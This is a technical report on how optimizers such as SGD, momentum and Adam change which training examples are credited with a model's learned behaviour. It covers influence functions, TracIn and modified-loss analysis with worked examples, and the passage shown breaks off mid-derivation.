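# How the choice of optimizer shapes which training examples are responsible for learned behaviour

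## What makes a training example responsible, and what an optimizer does to it

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a set of examples. The optimizer is the rule that turns examples into adjustments. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimizer in common use, and momentum, Adam and AdamW build on it. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Its older methods come from statistics, where the fitted model often does not depend on the procedure used to find it. A trained neural network usually does depend on that procedure, so two optimizers can start from the same parameters, receive the same examples in the same order, and still produce different models.

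Two optimizers can also give weight to different examples during training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, trained the same architecture on the same data set with SGD and again with Adam, and calculated a value for every training example under each. The two sets of values were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.06. An engineer who kept only the most valuable examples would therefore keep a largely different set under Adam than under SGD.

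For language models, the learned behaviour may be a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as flattery or deception. A developer who finds an unwanted disposition would want to know which examples produced it, so they can remove or rewrite them before training again. Tracing the disposition to data also helps the developer judge whether the next model, perhaps trained with another optimizer, will learn it too.

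### Losses, gradients and curvature

The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. For a language model, it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The per-example gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss on $z$.

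Training proceeds in steps. At step $t$ the optimizer receives a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples and averages their gradients into a batch gradient,

$$g_t = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move in response.

The usual measure of curvature is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Goh's essay *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) analyses the effect of curvature in the simplest case, a bowl-shaped quadratic loss. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so errors shrink much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. The same factor determines how long a single example's effect lasts, so if one batch pushes the parameters along a flat direction,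 later steps take a long time to undo the push.

### Four update rules

SGD moves the parameters straight against the batch gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

The step is a sum of contributions from individual examples. Example $z$ contributes $-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ regardless of what else is in the batch or what came before, so deleting $z$ from that step removes exactly this term. Most data attribution methods rely on this property, often with little discussion.

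Heavy-ball momentum, which Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, credit to Polyak's work of 1964, adds a running sum $u_t$ of past gradients:

$$u_t = \mu\, u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, u_t.$$

The coefficient $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, and at $\mu = 0$ the rule is SGD again. The vector $u_t$ is the optimizer state, the numbers carried from one step to the next. An example's gradient has weight 1 at its own step, $\mu$ at the next, then $\mu^2$, and so on. With $\mu = 0.9$, it still has a weight of about 0.35 ten steps later. Under a constant gradient, the rule behaves like gradient descent with learning rate $\eta/(1-\mu)$ (derived in lecture slides from the University of Toronto), so steps are ten times as long when $\mu = 0.9$.

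Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages, one of gradients (the first moment, $m$) and one of squared gradients (the second moment, $v$):

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}$$

for the first moment and

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

for the second. Adam then rescales both averages and takes its step:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

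These operations act on each parameter separately. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade, and default to 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, which biases them towards zero early in training. The quantities with hats correct for this bias (steps count from $t = 1$). The constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

The division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is a preconditioner, a rescaling of the gradient before it changes the parameters, and it affects which examples move the parameters most. Suppose gradients on one parameter are typically of size 1 and gradients on another are typically of size 0.01. Example A affects only the first parameter, with gradient 1, and example B affects only the second, with gradient 0.01. SGD moves A's parameter a hundred times as far as B's. Adam divides each gradient by the typical size for its parameter,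 so the two moves are about equal. Kingma and Ba also consider a parameter whose gradient was zero at every previous step. The step is then at most $\eta(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, which is about 3.2 times the learning rate at the default settings. The size of the gradient cancels out, so a rare example that is the only one to affect some parameter can move it by more than the learning rate, even with a tiny gradient.

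AdamW adds weight decay, a steady shrinking of all parameters towards zero. In the form that *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives, its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t\, d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the same ratio of the two corrected moments as in Adam's step, and $\lambda$ here stands for the decay strength, often 0.01. An older way to shrink parameters is to add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the two coincide under SGD, once one rescales $\lambda$ by the learning rate, and that they differ under Adam. There the gradient of the penalty enters $m$ and $v$ along with everything else, so parameters with large typical gradients shrink less than the rest. AdamW keeps the decay out of both moments and shrinks every parameter at the same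 rate. No example appears in the decay term, yet the term does bear on responsibility, because it slowly erases old contributions. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.01, decay alone would reduce a contribution to about 37% of its size over 100,000 steps.

### Responsibility as a counterfactual

A training example is responsible for a behaviour if the behaviour would have been different without it. Making this precise requires a measure of the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (2026) allows any number that varies smoothly with the parameters, and notes that most work uses the loss on one chosen query $z'$. We also need to define "without it", and three definitions are in common use.

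The leave-one-out effect compares two complete trainings. Write $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the model that a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces from data set $D$. Then

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z; z') = \ell(\mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{z\}), z') - \ell(\mathcal{A}(D), z'),$$

and a positive value means that $z$ was helping. This is the right quantity for a developer who plans to delete the example and train again. The optimizer is part of $\mathcal{A}$, so it belongs to the definition from the start. So do the random starting parameters and the random order of the data, and one must either hold these fixed or average over them.

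The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect concerns one run that has already happened. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, drop $z$ from the single step $s$ at which it occurred, replay every other batch in its original order, and compare the final losses:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z; z') = \ell(\theta'_T, z') - \ell(\theta_T, z').$$

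Here $\theta_T$ are the final parameters of the actual run and $\theta'_T$ those of the replay. The definition suits someone who wants to explain a particular model, including its training history. Language models often see each example only once, so when an example appears can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues describe an early text about quantum computing, which has little effect on the final model if many later texts teach the same material, but keeps its effect if few do.

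The data Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat the examples as players and the performance of the trained model as the payoff. Let $U(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$ alone, and $n$ the number of examples. The value of $z$ is

$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \big[\,U(S\cup\{z\}) - U(S)\,\big].$$

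The value of $z$ is the average gain in performance from adding it to a subset of the other examples, averaged first over all subsets of each size and then over sizes. The case for this formula is that, up to a constant factor, it is the only one that satisfies three fairness conditions: an example that never changes performance gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and values add up when performance scores do. These conditions make it attractive for paying people for their data. It is less obviously suited to explaining one model, since nearly all of the subsets in the sum are data sets on which nobody trained anything. Ghorbani and Zou state that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data.

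Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values can differ even in a model with a single parameter. Suppose the parameter starts at $\theta = 0$ and the data set holds two copies of the same example. The loss on each copy is $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$, and this loss is also the behaviour of interest. Training to convergence on either copy alone gives $\theta = 1$, as does training on both, so deleting one copy changes nothing and both leave-one-out effects are zero. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.25, because adding it to an empty data set lowers the loss by 0.5, adding it when the other copy is already present lowers the loss by 0, and the Shapley value is the average of the two.

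Now suppose that training stops after two steps, with one copy per step, at a learning rate of 0.5 for the early copy and 0.1 for the late one. SGD takes $\theta$ to 0.5 and then to 0.55. Without the early copy, $\theta$ would have ended at 0.1, and without the late copy, at 0.5, so the trajectory-specific effects are 0.304 for the early copy and 0.024 for the late one. Adam with its default decay rates also takes $\theta$ to 0.5, but then to 0.593, and the effects become 0.346 and 0.011. The late copy's effect is less than half what it was under SGD because, without that copy, the early copy's gradient, still present in the first moment, would have moved $\theta$ to 0.567 anyway.

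All of these definitions hold the training procedure fixed and vary the data, but one could equally hold the data fixed and vary the procedure. *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) considers a model that fails on some group of people. The data seem responsible if more representative data would have prevented the failure, and the algorithm seems responsible if another algorithm would have prevented it on the same data. Both can be true at once. The paper extends the Shapley value to divide credit between the algorithm and the data. If switching from Adam to SGD would remove a behaviour, a list of responsible examples is at best a partial explanation of it.

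### Two cheaper scores

Computing leave-one-out exactly requires a new training run for each example, and computing the Shapley value exactly requires a number of runs that grows exponentially with the size of the data set, so in practice people estimate them.

The simplest estimate is TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It involves no deletion. It follows the loss on the query $z'$ through training and credits each fall or rise to the examples in use at that step. For a small step, the change in the query's loss is approximately

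$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}, z') - \ell(\theta_t, z') \approx \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

Pruthi and colleagues then replace $\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ with the SGD step and give each member of the batch its own term. Summed over all the steps at which $z$ occurred, the score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z; z') = \sum_{t\,:\,B_t \ni z} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z').$$

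The dot product is large when the training example and the query move the parameters in the same direction. Examples with positive scores are called "proponents" of the query, and those with negative scores "opponents". To avoid storing the parameters at every step, the practical version evaluates the gradients at a few saved checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues see an advantage over leave-one-out when the training set contains near-copies, because deleting one copy changes little even though the copies together matter.

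The replacement is the step that assumes SGD. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the idealized form of the method assumes batches of one example and gradient updates without momentum. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes TracIn as exact for SGD, which slightly overstates its accuracy, because the approximation holds only for small steps. In the two-copy model, the early copy's score is 0.5, but SGD's first step lowered the loss by 0.375. Adam raises a different problem. Under both optimizers, the parameter is at 0 when the early copy arrives and at 0.5 when the late one does, so the formula gives the same scores for both, 0.5 for the early copy and 0.025 for the late one. Adam's second step, on the late copy, actually lowered the loss by 0.042.

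Pruthi and colleagues wrote that the formula should change for Adam and similar optimizers, but expected the checkpoint version to keep the same form. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) disputes that expectation. It calls the use of an SGD formula on a model trained with AdamW "optimizer mismatch", and the update rules support the objection. Removing an example from an AdamW step changes $g_t$, and through it both moments. Because the second moment depends on the square of the gradient and sits in a denominator, the effect of the removal is no longer a separate term that can be subtracted, but depends on the other examples in the batch and on earlier gradients.

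The classical influence function takes a different route and aims at the leave-one-out effect directly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that exactly minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. They add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to the loss on $z$ and ask how the minimum shifts. The rate of change is $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z)$, with $H$ the Hessian of the average loss. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the query's loss is

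$$\ell(\hat\theta_{-z}, z') - \ell(\hat\theta, z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z).$$

The inverse Hessian accounts for the effect of the other examples. A single example can shift the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but only a little where the loss curves sharply, because a large shift there would raise the loss on the other examples too much.

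The formula contains no learning rate, batch order or optimizer state, so an optimizer can affect the score only through the parameters $\hat\theta$ at which the formula is evaluated. Wang and colleagues point out that two copies of one example always receive the same score, however far apart they came in training. Leaving out these details is not a defect under Koh and Liang's assumptions, because they take the average loss to be strictly convex. Such a loss has a single minimum, and every optimizer that reaches it reaches the same parameters.

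When a neural network has more parameters than examples, its training loss has many minima. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the one a network reaches depends on the details of the optimization; on a quadratic loss, for instance, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to where it started. Retraining from scratch without $z$ may therefore reach a minimum that could not be predicted by any calculation around $\hat\theta$. Bae and colleagues argue that the influence function formula approximates a different counterfactual, which reduces the weight of $z$ while keeping the model close to its present parameters and its present predictions on the other data. That may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but the formula can't account for how a fresh run with Adam would select a minimum without the example.

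## Theory: the modified loss of gradient descent and SGD, read example by example

Since two optimizers can reach different minima of the same training loss, a theory of responsibility needs some account of how the steps themselves steer the parameters. The usual starting point is gradient flow, the smooth path $\theta(t)$ that heads straight down the training loss at every instant:

$$\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i).$$

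Gradient flow has no learning rate and no batches. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all $n$ examples at every step, and SGD both approach gradient flow as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, so any difference between the two must come from the finite size of their steps.

Backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical study of differential equations, accounts for the finite step size by adding small terms to the gradient flow equation. These terms are chosen so that the smooth solution of the modified equation passes through the optimizer's discrete steps. If the right-hand side of the modified equation is the negative gradient of some function, that function is the modified loss, and the optimizer roughly follows gradient flow on it. The extra terms are a form of implicit regularization, since they are not part of the training objective. They depend on the training examples,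 so one can ask which examples they involve.

A model with one parameter and two training examples is enough to show most of what follows. The losses are

$$A(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2, \qquad B(\theta) = 2(\theta+1)^2.$$

Example A pulls the parameter towards 1 and example B pulls it towards −1. A has curvature 1 and B has curvature 4. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

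### One step of gradient descent

The derivation for full-batch gradient descent comes from Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. Write $f = -\nabla L$ for the direction of gradient flow, and suppose that the modified equation has the form

$$\dot\theta = f(\theta) + \eta f_1(\theta) + \dots$$

with a correction $f_1$ still to find. Follow its solution from $\theta_0$ for a time $\eta$. A Taylor expansion gives

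$$\theta(\eta) = \theta_0 + \eta\,\dot\theta(0) + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\ddot\theta(0) + O(\eta^3).$$

The first derivative is $f + \eta f_1$, by the equation itself. The chain rule gives the second derivative as $f' f$, plus terms that contain further factors of $\eta$. Here $f'$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, which equals $-H$, minus the Hessian of the loss. Collecting powers of $\eta$,

$$\theta(\eta) = \theta_0 + \eta f + \eta^2\big(f_1 + \tfrac12 f' f\big) + O(\eta^3).$$

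One step of gradient descent lands on $\theta_0 + \eta f$ and has no $\eta^2$ term, so the bracketed quantity must vanish:

$$f_1 = -\tfrac12 f' f = -\tfrac12 H \nabla L = -\tfrac14 \nabla \|\nabla L\|^2.$$

The last equality holds because the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2H\nabla L$. The correction is therefore itself a negative gradient, and adding it to $-\nabla L$ gives the modified loss

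$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

We can check this by training on A alone. One gradient step from 0 reaches 0.1. Gradient flow for time 0.1 reaches only 0.0952, because the gradient shrinks along the way, while the discrete step uses the starting gradient throughout. The modified loss is A's loss multiplied by 1.05, and its gradient flow reaches 0.0997. In general, using the modified loss reduces the gap between gradient flow and a single discrete step from order $\eta^2$ to order $\eta^3$. The approximation requires a learning rate below a bound that Barrett and Dherin did not calculate for real networks, and experiments have to determine whether real training stays below it.

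The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the global minima of $L$ are also the global minima of the modified loss. Yet the penalty can still affect which of them training reaches. Barrett and Dherin demonstrate this with a model that has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input $x$ by $ab$. Trained on one example with target $y$, it fits perfectly at every point where $ab = y/x$, a whole curve of minima. With a squared-error loss, the modified loss is the original loss times

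$$1 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,x^2(a^2+b^2),$$

which is larger where the parameters are larger. In their simulations, larger learning rates did lead to minima with smaller $a^2+b^2$. The data set was one example throughout, so a change in the final model came entirely from the size of the step.

### One epoch of SGD

SGD divides the data into $m = n/b$ batches, with average losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$, and takes one step on each. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, expand a whole epoch, meaning one pass through the data, in powers of the learning rate. By the time batch $j$ arrives, the earlier batches have moved the parameters by about $-\eta\sum_{k<j}\nabla L_k$. This displacement changes the gradient of batch $j$ by an amount that depends on that batch's own Hessian $H_j$. With every quantity on the right taken at $\theta_0$,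 the epoch ends at

$$\theta_m = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j\nabla L_k + O(m^3\eta^3).$$

The second-order term, unlike the first-order term, depends on the sequence of the batches, and Smith and colleagues average it over all possible sequences. Every sequence has a reverse, so on average each pair of batches contributes half of $H_j\nabla L_k$ and half of $H_k\nabla L_j$.

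Gradient flow over the same stretch of time, $m\eta$, has a second-order term too, and it is $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_j\sum_k H_j\nabla L_k$. This agrees with the SGD average for every pair of different batches. The only surplus is the set of terms with $j = k$, in which a batch acts on itself, and a penalty has to cancel them. The result is

$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{SGD}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k(\theta)\|^2.$$

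The modified loss of gradient descent penalizes the squared norm of the average gradient, while that of SGD penalizes the average squared norm of the batch gradients. The two penalties differ whenever the batch gradients differ, because opposing gradients cancel when averaged but their squared norms do not.

This result assumes that each example occurs exactly once per epoch, the learning rate is constant, and the contents of each batch are fixed, so that only the order of the batches is random. It also assumes that $m\eta$ is small enough for terms of order $(m\eta)^3$ to be negligible, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation, since an epoch usually contains many batches. The modified loss describes the average endpoint over all orders, and a single run may end elsewhere. However, if a second epoch goes through the same batches in reverse, the order-dependent parts cancel,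 and that run follows the modified loss to this accuracy.

The smallness assumption is the most doubtful one because, as Beneventano (2023) points out in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, the curvature of a neural network's loss often grows during training until it is comparable to $1/\eta$, and $m\eta$ times the curvature is then not small. His analysis drops the restriction on curvature, though it still requires the parameters to move only a short way, and it recovers the formula above as a special case. In general, the penalty remains along flat directions of the loss and mostly disappears along steep ones. Interpreting the penalty in terms of examples is therefore safest along the flat directions, where an example's effect on the parameters also lasts longest.

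In the model with A and B, let each example be its own batch. The two possible orders end at −0.34 and −0.26 (calculated two subsections below), with a mean of −0.30. Gradient flow over the same time reaches −0.236, and gradient flow on the SGD modified loss reaches −0.284. The penalty in the modified loss therefore removes about three quarters of gradient flow's error relative to the mean. The rest comes from the neglected higher-order terms, which are not tiny here because B's loss curves so steeply.

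### Which pairs of examples the penalties couple

The squared norm of an average expands into dot products between the vectors being averaged, so both penalties can be written as sums over pairs of examples. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (Dherin, 2023) does this expansion for a network trained on two tasks at once. The extension to all pairs of training examples, and the comparison of full-batch descent with SGD that uses it, are this report's own derivations from the published formulas, not findings of those papers.

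Write $g_i = \nabla\ell(\theta, z_i)$ for the gradient of example $i$. The full-batch penalty becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2 = \frac{\eta}{4n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_i\cdot g_j,$$

and the SGD penalty, since $n = mb$, becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k}\|\nabla L_k\|^2 = \frac{\eta}{4nb}\sum_{k}\;\sum_{i,j\,\in\,B_k} g_i\cdot g_j.$$

Full-batch descent couples every pair of examples with the same small weight. SGD's average penalty couples two examples only if they share a batch, but with a weight $m$ times as large. With 1,000 examples in batches of ten, $m$ is 100, so at the same learning rate, two examples in the same batch are coupled 100 times as strongly as under full-batch descent.

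Most training runs draw new batches for every epoch, which spreads the coupling around. Smith and colleagues also calculate the expected modified loss under random batches, and expanding their formula in the same way gives each pair of different examples a weight of

$$\frac{\eta}{4n^2}\cdot\frac{n(b-1)}{b(n-1)}.$$

For the numbers above, this is about 90% of the full-batch weight. The coupling of an example with itself, $\|g_i\|^2$, keeps its hundredfold weight, because an example always shares a batch with itself. Averaged over random batches, SGD therefore mainly adds a penalty on the size of each example's gradient to the full-batch penalty. With batches of one example, only this added penalty remains.

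The difference affects what one example contributes. Suppose that $z_i$ disappears from the sums while the factors of $n$ stay as they are. Under full-batch descent on a large data set, the modified loss loses approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell(\theta, z_i) + \frac{\eta}{2}\, g_i\cdot\nabla L\Big],$$

whereas under SGD with batches of one it loses

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell(\theta, z_i) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|g_i\|^2\Big].$$

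The first term is the same in both. The second term depends on whether the example's gradient agrees with the rest of the data in full-batch descent, but only on the size of that gradient in SGD. At this order, an example whose gradient opposes the majority, such as a mislabelled or unusual one, therefore lowers the full-batch penalty and raises the SGD penalty. The second term carries a factor of $\eta$ and is small at any one moment, so it matters mainly where the loss is nearly flat, as it is along a curve of minima.

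A and B show that the effect also occurs when no parameter value fits both examples. The average loss is lowest at −0.6, where their gradients are −1.6 and 1.6. These cancel, so the full-batch penalty is zero there and full-batch descent converges to exactly −0.6. The SGD penalty depends on the sum of the squared gradients, which is lower slightly closer to −1 because B's gradient shrinks four times as fast as A's grows. The SGD modified loss therefore has its minimum at −0.641. When SGD runs at the same constant learning rate with a new random order each epoch, the parameter at the end of an epoch averages −0.652 in the long run. For the same two examples, going from a full batch to batches of one moves the result towards B.

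### An earlier gradient acts through later curvature

An example's effect on a single run depends on the order of the examples, which an average over orders does not show. If A comes first, its gradient at 0 is −1, so the parameter moves to 0.1. The gradient of B at 0.1 is 4.4, and the second step ends at −0.34. If B comes first, the parameter moves to −0.4. A's gradient there is −1.4, and the second step ends at −0.26. Training on B alone ends at −0.4, so dropping A changes the result by 0.06 when A comes first and by 0.14 when it comes last.

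Two separate things happen to A. When it comes first, it pushes the parameter by 0.1, and B's step then undoes 40% of the push, because B's gradient is 0.4 larger at 0.1 than at 0. In general, dropping the first of two batches removes a displacement of

$$-\eta\,(I - \eta H_2)\,\nabla L_1(\theta_0),$$

where $H_2$ is the later batch's Hessian. The earlier gradient survives only after the later batch's curvature has acted on it. When A comes last, nothing follows to undo its push, and the push is larger to begin with, since B has carried the parameter further from where A pulls it. TracIn captures the larger late push, but it credits the early one with its full length of 0.1 and overlooks the later erosion.

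If A and B share a batch and their gradients add up in one joint step, the parameter goes to −0.30, and dropping A changes that by 0.10. Relative to the joint step, the order A, B adds a displacement of $\eta^2 H_B\nabla A = -0.04$, and the order B, A adds $\eta^2 H_A\nabla B = +0.04$. The gap between the two endpoints is, to second order,

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\big(H_B\nabla A - H_A\nabla B\big).$$

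In this model the formula is exact and gives −0.08. The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields, which measures whether their flows give the same result in either order.

Dherin derived the bracket for continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. For two successive steps, the modified equation contains the sum of the two losses and a squared-gradient penalty for each, as in the average over orders, plus $\frac{\eta}{2}$ times the bracket. Swapping the batches reverses the sign of the bracket term only. With that term included, the smooth path for A and B ends at −0.314 or −0.254, depending on the order; the true endpoints are −0.34 and −0.26. Gradient flow on the summed loss would give −0.236 for both orders.

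A model with many parameters brings a complication. The bracket is usually not the gradient of any function, so no modified loss that depends on $\theta$ alone can represent a particular order. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, get around this by letting the modified loss depend on the parameters at the start of the sequence as well. For two steps, their loss contains the term

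$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla L_2(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_1(\theta_0),$$

which is lower when the second batch's gradient points the same way as the first batch's gradient did at the start. A longer gradient would lower it too, though another term in the same loss works against that.

This appears to conflict with other results. Dherin finds that training on two tasks in one joint step adds a penalty on the dot product of their gradients, which he calls the conflict term, and that this penalty pushes the two gradients apart. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), a paper on training networks that adapt quickly to new tasks, concludes that successive SGD steps on batches from one task push the batches' gradients into alignment. The SGD modified loss of Smith and colleagues has no coupling between the gradients of different batches.

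All of these hold, because they compare SGD with different baselines. Gradient flow lets each batch's gradient adjust to the other's influence as the parameters move, and at second order each makes half the adjustment. In a joint step neither gradient adjusts to the other, and relative to gradient flow that omission appears as a penalty on agreement. In a sequence the later gradient adjusts fully and the earlier one not at all, which averages to half each over the two orders, just as in gradient flow. Compared with a joint step, however, the same average is a displacement of

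$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\big(\nabla L_1\cdot\nabla L_2\big),$$

which increases alignment. The statement that SGD favours agreement between examples is incomplete until one adds what the comparison is.

The bracket also expands into pairs of examples. Each batch gradient and Hessian is an average over examples, so the bracket of two batches is the average of the brackets between every example in the first and every example in the second. These are exactly the pairs that the average SGD penalty with fixed batches leaves out, since it covers only pairs within a batch. Examples in different batches therefore affect each other through the order of the batches. When every epoch uses a random order, each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, and the bracket contributes noise that averages out. Language models are usually trained in planned stages, with general text first, then instruction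 data, then preference data, so the order of the stages is fixed and its effect does not average out.

### How well the bracket predicts real order effects

The formula describes two small steps. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) tested how well it predicts the effect of data order over one or more steps, using language models with one to eight billion parameters. The method computes the bracket for two data sets at the starting parameters and takes its dot product with the gradient of a target loss. The sign of the result predicts which order will give the lower target loss. For instruction data sorted by type of task, the prediction was right in 471 of 480 cases with one step on each data set. With twenty steps on each, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

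In a longer series of trials on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy declined more gradually, from 93% at one step to 81.5% at twenty and 65% at fifty. The main experiments trained only part of the final layer, about 1–2% of the parameters, but accuracy stayed near 81% when Sweeney extended training to the last eight layers. These are good results for a second-order formula evaluated once at the start, but a real training stage is much longer than fifty steps.

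Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, tested a much longer horizon. They trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian text, raising the share of one language for 4,000 steps and lowering it for the next 4,000, or the reverse, so that the totals were equal. The model generally ended up better at the language it had seen more of in the second half. The bracket gave the right direction of change at three of the four checkpoints, but the predicted sizes were poor. They trained with Adam, which their theory does not cover, and list this as one possible cause of the errors, along with noise and the length of the intervention.

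Dherin conjectured that a large bracket between tasks may be connected with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill while a network learns a new one. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested this on small image classifiers trained with plain SGD. For single steps at learning rates up to 0.01, the measured gap between the two orders was 99–100% of the predicted gap. A harder test used the size of the bracket during the first twenty steps of a new task to rank pairs of tasks by how much of the old task the network would eventually forget. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.81 on three data sets where the network had learned the old task well and forgot it slowly, but −0.12 for a network that had reached only 78% accuracy on the old tasks.

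Kwapong traces the failure to the gradient left over from the old task. In the well-trained networks it was at most 7% as large as the new task's gradient, but in the half-trained network the two were almost equal. When the leftover gradient is large, the new task changes the old loss at first order in the learning rate, which the bracket, a second-order quantity, does not capture. In data attribution, a small bracket between two examples therefore shows only that swapping their order would make little difference, and one may still change the other's effect.

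Most of this work concerns whole data sets. The blog post *the training example lie bracket* computes the bracket between two individual training examples on an actual network, which is the level that matters for responsibility, and reports that this takes a reasonable amount of compute. Outputs whose probabilities the loss function modelled badly tended to depend more on the order of the examples. The post hypothesises that the bad modelling caused this dependence.

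The formulas above assume an optimizer whose updates each depend only on the current gradient. In Sweeney's trials, the bracket score was right 81.5% of the time after twenty SGD steps per source, but only 57% of the time after twenty AdamW steps. This may be partly because momentum changes the size of the order effect. With plain SGD, swapping two batches changes the result by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that a running average of past gradients is enough to make that amount proportional to $\eta$, because the average gives the same gradient a different weight depending on when it arrives.

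## Theory: how momentum and Adam change the modified loss

Momentum and Adam keep a state built from gradients at many earlier parameter values, so the derivations for gradient descent and SGD do not directly cover them. In *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) replace every earlier parameter value with the current one and collect the resulting errors in a correction term. The result is an optimizer without memory that takes nearly the same steps. In the cases below, the correction usually penalizes or rewards large gradients.

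Cattaneo and Shigida developed the method to study generalization, meaning how well a trained model does on data it has not seen. Their paper and the two related papers on Adam discussed below do not assign credit to individual training examples. The example-by-example interpretations and small numerical checks below are this report's additions, derived from the published formulas with short calculations.

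### The memory correction for momentum

Heavy-ball momentum steps along a weighted sum of all gradients so far:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_{k=0}^{t}\mu^k\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-k}).$$

Suppose that training uses the full batch and has run long enough for this sum to settle. Each recent step then moved the parameters by about $\frac{\eta}{1-\mu}$ times the current gradient, so $k$ steps ago they were at approximately

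$$\theta_{t-k} \approx \theta_t + \frac{k\eta}{1-\mu}\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The gradient at that earlier point differed from the current gradient by the Hessian times the displacement:

$$\nabla L(\theta_{t-k}) \approx \nabla L(\theta_t) + \frac{k\eta}{1-\mu}\,H\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Putting this into the sum requires two standard series, $\sum_k \mu^k = \frac{1}{1-\mu}$ and $\sum_k k\mu^k = \frac{\mu}{(1-\mu)^2}$. The update becomes

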